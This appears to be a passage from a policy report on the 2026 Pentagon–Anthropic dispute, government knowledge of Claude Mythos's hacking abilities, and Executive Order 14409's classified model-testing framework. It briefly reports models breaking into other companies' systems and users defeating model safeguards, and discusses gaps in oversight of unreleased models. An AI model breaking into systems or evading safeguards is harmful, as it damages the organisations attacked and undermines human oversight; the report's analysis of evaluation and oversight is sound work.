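On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. Claude had already been part of US operations in Venezuela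 and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The 2010 law he cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

On 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept some limits, and it had more technical control than Anthropic.

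| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| What the company can change after delivery | Nothing, though it can supply a new model | The safety filters, which it runs itself |
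| What the company can check | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Whether users cross its limits, according to OpenAI |

Michael based his case on the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, but OpenAI kept more power to interfere with its service than Anthropic did. The Pentagon could reply that this power matters less when the company has agreed to allow every lawful use.

### The court cases

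Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not let it respond first. By then government lawyers had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the model was running on military systems. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company.

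But the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, declined to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

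On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that favoured the executive. Lin's judgment did not lift the exclusion that the Washington court upheld.

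### What the dispute did to the flow of information

Court documents show that many officials lost access to Claude within days. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and others cut off their staff's access or began removing Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's order restored the earlier position but left each agency free to choose another supplier lawfully.

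Anthropic and the government stayed in contact at other levels. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, although other Commerce Department offices had removed the company's products. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before announcing the model on 7 April. The ban therefore mainly affected people who used Claude in their work. They presumably learned less about Claude in March, but nobody has identified a specific finding that the government missed as a result.

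Some people in the industry also predicted that companies would become less candid. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. This is plausible, since Anthropic had told the Pentagon what its model could not safely do and had lost its contracts after a dispute over the resulting limits. On the other hand, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and OpenAI's deal came with plans for a working group in which company leaders and Pentagon staff would discuss new capabilities. But signing an agreement is easier than volunteering an unwelcome finding, and outsiders cannot tell how many findings companies keep to themselves.

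Amodei's emails also contained capability information, but the Pentagon treated it mainly as a bargaining position. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael describes the limits as an attempt to constrain the department more than the law does. Anthropic made that reading easier by also defending the limits as essential to its founding purpose. Officials had to separate technical evidence about Claude's reliability from the company's principles and commercial interests. A CAISI test of Claude on military targeting tasks could have given both sides evidence that did not come from Anthropic.

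The same memorandum warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable it during a war. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a delivered model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon's evaluators test each new Claude model before approving it, so somebody in the department probably knew this. Department rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the officials who recommended the designation relied on an analysis from the chief information officer.

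This may be a case of fragmentation inside one department, in which Michael did not know what the Pentagon's evaluators knew. No public document records whether he asked them. If Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, better information would not have changed the decision. The Washington court's majority would say that the department judged the risk reasonably on the evidence it had.

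## Who knew what about Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic let its staff use an early version of its next model. The company had seen signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic says in its technical description of the model that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model for harmful behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company. Three days later, just as Anthropic was about to learn something that officials needed to know, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

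### What Mythos Preview could do

Claude Mythos Preview was built for general use but proved very good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested it. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then took different files, ran the program to check their guesses and wrote up what they found. A final copy reviewed each report and filtered out minor flaws.

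In this way the staff found previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill from finding one, and Mythos Preview was much better at it than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice. When Anthropic staff repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, they ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest level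 was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack overnight and had a working one by morning.

Claude Mythos's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, so officials would have learned little by asking which companies were building hacking tools.

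Outsiders could check few of these findings in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let it prove later that it already had them. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

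UK AISI gave officials evidence that did not come from the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Because the simulated network had no active defenders, UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them. The model failed a second simulation, centred on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls.

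These first results understated what the model could do. UK AISI later received a newer build, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck, since a model that succeeds 45% of the time would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But no model had finished the second simulation before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the build Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than an early one that some testers had used, and that the early one was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

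Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and put the April build about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure skill at writing attacks, and the evidence for a large improvement in finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Officials therefore had weaker evidence that the model could find flaws other tools would miss than that attackers would exploit known flaws more quickly.

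### Who heard, who tested and who had the model

Anthropic warned officials about Claude Mythos before it told the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company was privately telling top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The report came 33 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

The first briefings may have come earlier. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full abilities before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. If both of Anthropic's statements are accurate, officials heard about the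 model in March, while the Pentagon was declaring the company a supply chain risk.

About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the security of such models on a call with the heads of leading AI companies, according to heise online, which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. On launch day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

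Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, mostly technology and security companies, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not put the model on general sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), a company official said Anthropic had also briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

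Politico reported that CAISI, the testing center inside the Commerce Department, was testing the model's hacking skill by 14 April. *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026) repeated the claim, which Reuters could not confirm at the time. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 later included a score for Mythos Preview, confirming that CAISI had tested the model. Politico also reported that staff on at least three congressional committees had received or requested briefings from the company.

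Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA cites two unnamed people who said the agency was using the model by about 20 April. One of them said the NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. At the time, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was defending the supply chain designation in court. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which draws partly on the Financial Times, reports that the NSA searched its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then explored using the model in offensive operations.

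CISA had no access, according to two unnamed people cited in Axios' April *Scoop* on the agency. The Treasury had none either, but its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to get it within days, a source told Bloomberg, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed agencies that officials were working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model". On 17 April a spokesperson for the White House's Office of Management and Budget, where Barbaccia works, said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). That day Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei to discuss government use of the model.

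The table marks a fact "official" if an agency or Anthropic stated it on the record, "named" if a press report named its source, and "unnamed" if a press report did not name its source. All dates are from 2026.

| Body | Briefed | Tested the model, or ran a test with it | Had access | Used it in its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No report | Before launch (official) | Before launch (official) | For testing (official) |
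| US testing center | By 7 April, through its parent department (unnamed) | By 14 April (unnamed); score published in July (official) | By 14 April (unnamed) | No report |
| NSA | No report | Tried it on classified systems by 11 June (named) | By about 20 April (unnamed) | By about 20 April (unnamed) |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Anthropic would not say | No report | Some, in April (unnamed) | Some, in April (unnamed) |
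| CISA | By 7 April (unnamed) | No report | None in late April; full access around 10 June (unnamed) | By 6 July (unnamed) |
| Treasury | Bessent knew by 7 April (unnamed) | No report | Sought it in mid-April (unnamed) | No report |
| White House | Vance on a call about a week before launch (unnamed); Wiles met Amodei on 17 April (official) | No report | No report | No report |
| Other agencies' technology chiefs | 7 and 8 May (unnamed) | No report | Many still without it in early June (unnamed) | No report |

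Most of the American entries rely on unnamed sources. The account of CISA's delay is better supported than any single entry because three news organisations reported consistent stages of it between April and July, though they may have shared some sources. The Pentagon row is the weakest because it relies on one person.

### Missing guidance, then an audit

Agency technology chiefs learned about Claude Mythos mainly from its developer, Anthropic. The company briefed them on 7 and 8 May about defending their networks, and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

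Many chiefs had expected to hear from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. "Nobody briefed us," one person told Defense One (*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026), blaming the office for "zero communication". Another described a "general prohibition" on further contact with Anthropic. All five people who spoke of such complaints were unnamed, and they disagreed on some points. One said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, but warned that access alone would not be enough, because agencies would still have to check each flaw the model flagged and decide what to do about it.

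In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office, House members asked Cairncross to plan how the government would handle large numbers of flaw reports from AI models and to give trusted defenders wider access to the tools.

By June, officials were discussing having CISA scan other agencies' networks with Mythos. A White House official confirmed that CISA did not yet use the model but called access "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said publicly that using AI to secure systems would involve "a training curve".

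CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, according to a US official and a second person cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official said Cairncross's office had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. Some power and water companies had about a week's head start, because Anthropic announced on 2 June that roughly 150 new partners, including some from those industries, were joining Glasswing.

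Two days after CISA got Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, because of fears that users could defeat their safeguards. The order did not name Mythos Preview. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

On 6 July three unnamed people told Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws. CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across the government, was doing the work. Two of the people said the team had already found many flaws. CISA had gotten access to Mythos less than four weeks before. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had searched or how serious the flaws were (*US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit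 Government Code*, 2026).

### Mythos and the five steps

Anthropic discovered the ability within weeks, but it admits that late in its evaluation it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Mythos Preview had also scored near the maximum on many of the company's standard tests, so staff relied more on their own judgement. They learned most from the open-ended search for real flaws. The standard tests alone would have shown that the new model was better, but not by how much.

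Senior officials were told about Claude Mythos early. The technology chiefs who run agency networks were the ones who could act on the information, but they were not briefed until a month after the launch.

Officials understood the danger before they had worked out a response. Bessent took the warning seriously enough to call in the banks on the day of the launch. Yet on 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was still scrambling to understand the model's hacking abilities. Some of the delay came from distrust. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one administration official said the company was using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. But the same official said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

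Far less is public about sharing between agencies. The NSA had used Mythos on its own systems for weeks before CISA had the model, and no public report shows whether it told CISA what it had learned. CISA staff could have joined CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, but no public report shows whether they did.

Some of what the NSA learned about Mythos became public, but in two different versions. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, saying that intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems as an exercise and that it had found weaknesses within hours. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US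 systems during a government test* (2026), the official did not say that Mythos had exploited them that quickly. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published the results, so either account could be wrong. The difference matters because Epoch AI's analysis found a clear advance only in breaking into systems, not in finding flaws in them.

The decisions took longest. Senior officials warned the banks within a day of the launch, but CISA waited about nine weeks for the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, had estimated in April that rivals would release comparable models within 6 to 18 months. CISA's wait was about a third of the shorter estimate, and probably a larger share of the time rivals actually took, because OpenAI had released a limited preview of a comparable hacking model by 8 May.

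### Was the evidence divided, or was the response slow?

John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026) that the administration was "caught flat-footed" partly because of the supply chain designation. He reasons that a company the government has labelled a security risk will struggle to give officials a clear picture of what is coming. He calls this an information problem and recommends earlier, structured contact between officials and developers.

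The dates support only part of this. The designation did not prevent officials from being warned before the launch, or CAISI from testing the model within a week of it. Bailey's claim about surprise is better supported, because no evidence suggests that anyone in government expected such a jump before Anthropic reported it. Earlier notice would have had to come from inside the company in late February or early March, when the two sides were preparing to go to court. Officials also found the subject awkward. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that several people declined to discuss it because of the litigation.

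No official is known to have misjudged the model because they lacked a particular fact. The technology chiefs come closest, because they complained that nobody had briefed them. But they wanted the model because they already thought it was important, and Anthropic had published its main findings on 7 April. They lacked permission and instructions. The NSA's experience with the model might have helped CISA argue for access sooner, but nobody has shown that CISA doubted the model's value.

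It therefore seems more likely that top officials learned about Mythos quickly but defensive use of it lagged. Authority to act was divided. Anthropic chose who got access, the budget office denied giving any, National Cyber Director Cairncross was meant to coordinate, and Bessent was pressing for a stronger response. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) repeats reports that Bessent feared Cairncross was moving too slowly. He attributes the office's difficulty to its design, since Congress gave the director duties but few powers, leaving his influence dependent on the president's confidence in him. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone an executive order on the subject in May.

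Frazier wants Congress to give the office primary responsibility for cyber strategy and more say over agencies' cyber spending. That might have produced a decision sooner, but some agencies complained that the office had already blocked them from using Mythos, and a more powerful office could have blocked them more effectively.

Fable 5 may be a better example of divided evidence. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the model's release on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department restricted it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official says Anthropic knew users might defeat the model's safeguards and released it anyway. Between the release and the restriction, Amazon's chief executive told Bessent he was concerned that users could defeat the safeguards. If the officials who approved the release had not heard of this weakness, they made their decision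 without evidence they needed. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published the record of the approval.

Officials who wanted safeguards before agencies used the model had a reason for caution, because a list of flaws in government code would be useful to foreign spies. Private partners were also fixing products that federal agencies use, including those of Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, so the agencies probably benefited before they had the model themselves. The delay mattered most for code that only the government could search. The flaws that CISA's team found by July had probably been there in April, and the public does not know whether anyone else had already found them.

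### How much CISA's cuts explain

CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff and millions of dollars in funding since Trump returned to office, and he had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its next budget. The nominee for director had waited over a year for Senate confirmation. Andersen told lawmakers in April that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like". CISA would normally have led the work of deciding how a model like Mythos could help protect power, water and other essential services.

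The agency's smaller staff and lack of a confirmed leader could explain the delay even if no information was lost. An agency in that position has less influence in arguments about access and fewer people to turn meetings into plans. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, said such meetings must lead to plans to be useful. Axios noted in April that it was unclear whether the agency's turmoil had slowed its efforts to get the model.

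Three facts suggest that the cuts were not the main cause. The Treasury also lacked access to Mythos in mid-April, although its technology chief was seeking it and its secretary had already warned the banks about the model. The largest proposed cut was for the following year, so it could not have slowed anyone in April. And once CISA got Mythos, one of its teams was finding flaws within weeks, despite the cuts. Lack of access seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the cuts, at least for searching government code.

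The ban on Anthropic does not fully explain why some agencies lacked access either. Judge Lin had blocked the ban on 26 March, and the NSA used the model even though its parent department was still fighting the company. Agencies may have stayed cautious after the ruling for fear of crossing the White House, and the reported "general prohibition" is consistent with that.

Staff losses at CISA are more likely to have hurt the work that needs people. A water utility that learns of a dangerous flaw may need help deciding which pumps to take offline and when, and industrial equipment is harder to update than office computers. Nobody has reported how much of this help CISA gave between April and July.

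CISA's correspondence would help tell the causes apart. If the agency asked for Mythos in early April and the White House or Anthropic refused, the cuts explain little of the nine weeks. If it first asked in late May, the loss of staff and leadership is a much more likely reason.

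## Classified testing under Executive Order 14409, June to November 2026

In May 2026, while CISA waited for Mythos, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test new models, according to a Washington Post account cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The Nextgov/FCW article adds that the draft order then in circulation appeared to favour the intelligence agencies. President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days to review a new model. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

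### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Under the framework, developers can lend the government their models before release. The table shows the roles in the official Federal Register text.

| Body | Building the benchmark and framework | Deciding what counts as "covered" |
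|---|---|---|
| NSA | Builds | Its director decides |
| CISA | Builds | Advises |
| Treasury | Builds | No listed role |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises | No listed role |
| Rest of the Pentagon | No separate role | May advise |

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order gives CAISI no role, even though CAISI has testing agreements with developers. CAISI can contribute only through its parent, NIST, which advises on the design of the tests but not on their results.

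The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It requires the agencies to set a threshold for covered models and to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the threshold, but most commentators think it also covers the decision on whether each model meets it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, believes it also lets the director decide when to share assessments, according to a letter from his office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If he is right, General Joshua Rudd, the NSA director, sets the threshold, decides which models meet it and controls who receives the assessments.

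The framework must let a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before public release. Nondisclosure and security terms protect what the developer shares.

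The last clause states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It is often described as a ban on licensing, but officials can still restrict a model under another law, as they did ten days later.

### Trusted partners before there was a framework

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records. The directive barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

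Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute, Defense One reports. One department's decision cut off staff at the agency that another part of the government had just put in charge of judging such models. Divided authority clearly hindered the government's efforts to learn about the model, although the interruption was short.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners at officials' request. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public.

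*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the process as voluntary in name only, and these events are the main evidence for that view. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". A company that has watched officials disable a competitor's product has a strong reason to cooperate. But the restrictions lasted only weeks, and a licensing system would normally let officials refuse a release permanently.

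### The framework that officials kept private

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the tests were final. The official did not immediately give details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Asked about the framework's contents, an official said that some things were unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

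The next day officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others at the White House. They said they would not publish the framework, but they planned a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement.

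Outsiders know the framework's contents through unnamed people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

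Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. This avoids faults like those that hampered the 2024 tests of an early o1, but it also means the government learns about dangerous abilities late. If a developer finds one in March and plans a September launch, it has no reason under the framework to hand the model over before August.

The sources also said that employees would have limited access to a model under review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would for a month reduce the risk from internal use. It would also keep the people who know the model best from working with it while officials test it. Frequent contact with developers' staff had helped CAISI and UK AISI find flaws in 2025.

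### What falls outside the process

The benchmark measures only hacking ability. President Biden's order required companies to report test results on biological weapons and self-replication as well. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model covered.

The framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, whether they are American or Chinese. A White House official could argue that a 30-day review makes little sense for a Chinese model that no American agency can hold back. Some makers of American open models, however, fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look government-approved. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models.

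A developer may ask about a model still under development, but the 30 days count back from a planned release. If the company intends to keep the model for its own staff, there is no date to count from. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, raised this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August, after models had broken into other companies' systems during the summer. He noted that OpenAI's incident and part of Anthropic's involved models the public had never seen. He asked what officials most need to know about such models and whether a body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, could cover them, and he requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

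A developer can also decline to lend its model, though Breaking Defense (2026) observes that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in the same article of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice, the NSA would have to wait to test a reluctant developer's model until it went on sale, when a warning is least useful. Under section 3, the label would not then require the developer to do anything.

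Other companies may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Semafor's sources feared that companies without a briefing would not volunteer. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

The Congressional Research Service listed two further gaps in July: the criteria are too narrow and the review is too short. By UK AISI's estimates, thirty days is enough for one thorough round of testing. That leaves little time for a second round if the first finds something unexpected.

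### Alder's model in the new process

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, plans to give its new model to trusted partners on 1 October 2026 and to sell it in November. Alder's engineer has already seen the model take over a pump controller overnight. Evidence of this ability can fail to reach the government at six points.

1. Alder doesn't ask whether the model is covered. It may have decided to keep the model in-house, or it may not want to take part. Nobody in government learns anything through this channel.

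2. Alder asks, but the benchmark (in this example) tests attacks on office networks and contains no industrial controllers. The model scores just below the threshold, so the 30-day review never starts. Officials need share the assessment with Alder only "as appropriate". If they keep it back, nobody at Alder can point out the missing test.

3. The model passes the threshold, and Alder hands it over on 1 September. The engineer can no longer use it. Unless somebody wrote down the debugging tool and the overnight run, the NSA's evaluators have 30 days to find the ability again for themselves.

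4. The evaluators find it. Rudd consults CISA, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, as the order requires. He doesn't have to tell the Commerce Department. CAISI may be testing the same model under its own agreement with Alder, and could go on believing that the model is weak at such attacks.

5. CISA has the finding, but it is classified, and few managers of water plants have clearances. CISA needs the NSA's permission to send them an unclassified version. Otherwise the plants have to become trusted partners, and nobody outside the process knows how to qualify.

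6. The 30 days end on 1 October. Section 3 gives nobody the power to delay the release, so Alder can go ahead unless it agrees to wait or officials use a different law.

The fourth point is probably the easiest to repair. The order does not forbid the NSA and CAISI from comparing results, and both already belong to the TRAINS Taskforce. The fifth is harder because the finding itself is the reason for secrecy. An unclassified warning detailed enough to help a plant engineer may also be detailed enough to help an attacker.

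The order did create one way to pass warnings outwards. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, opened on 14 July to collect software flaws from industry and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse would help if Alder's model had found a hole in one brand of pump controller, since the manufacturer could fix it. It is less suited to handling a finding that a model can break into controllers in general. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

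### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

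The story relied on unnamed sources. In the reported part of her reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it and called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

During the pause, in July, CAISI still published its report on GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, the assessment of Kimi K3. Both models were Chinese, so officials may have made an exception for reports that showed foreign models behind American ones. CAISI had published few of its evaluations before June, so the public lost less than the headlines suggested, though it lost its best chance of seeing more of them.

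On 26 June, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

### Questions from Congress and advocacy groups

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which officials evaluate a model's risk, which decide on its release, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company can present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

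One of the five, Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee, may have known some of the answers and wanted them on the public record. If he didn't know them, secrecy had kept a senator who helps oversee the NSA from learning the basic division of responsibility.

The senators accepted that the June restrictions might have addressed a real danger. They objected that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one. They wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

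In September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urged Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already asked for these on 7 August, in freedom-of-information requests to Cairncross's office, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a document by 1 September, when the group sued and asked the court to order a quick release.

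Protect Democracy did not request the benchmark or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already revealed the rest to selected companies. It also argues that the records would soon be out of date, since developers release new models every few weeks or months.

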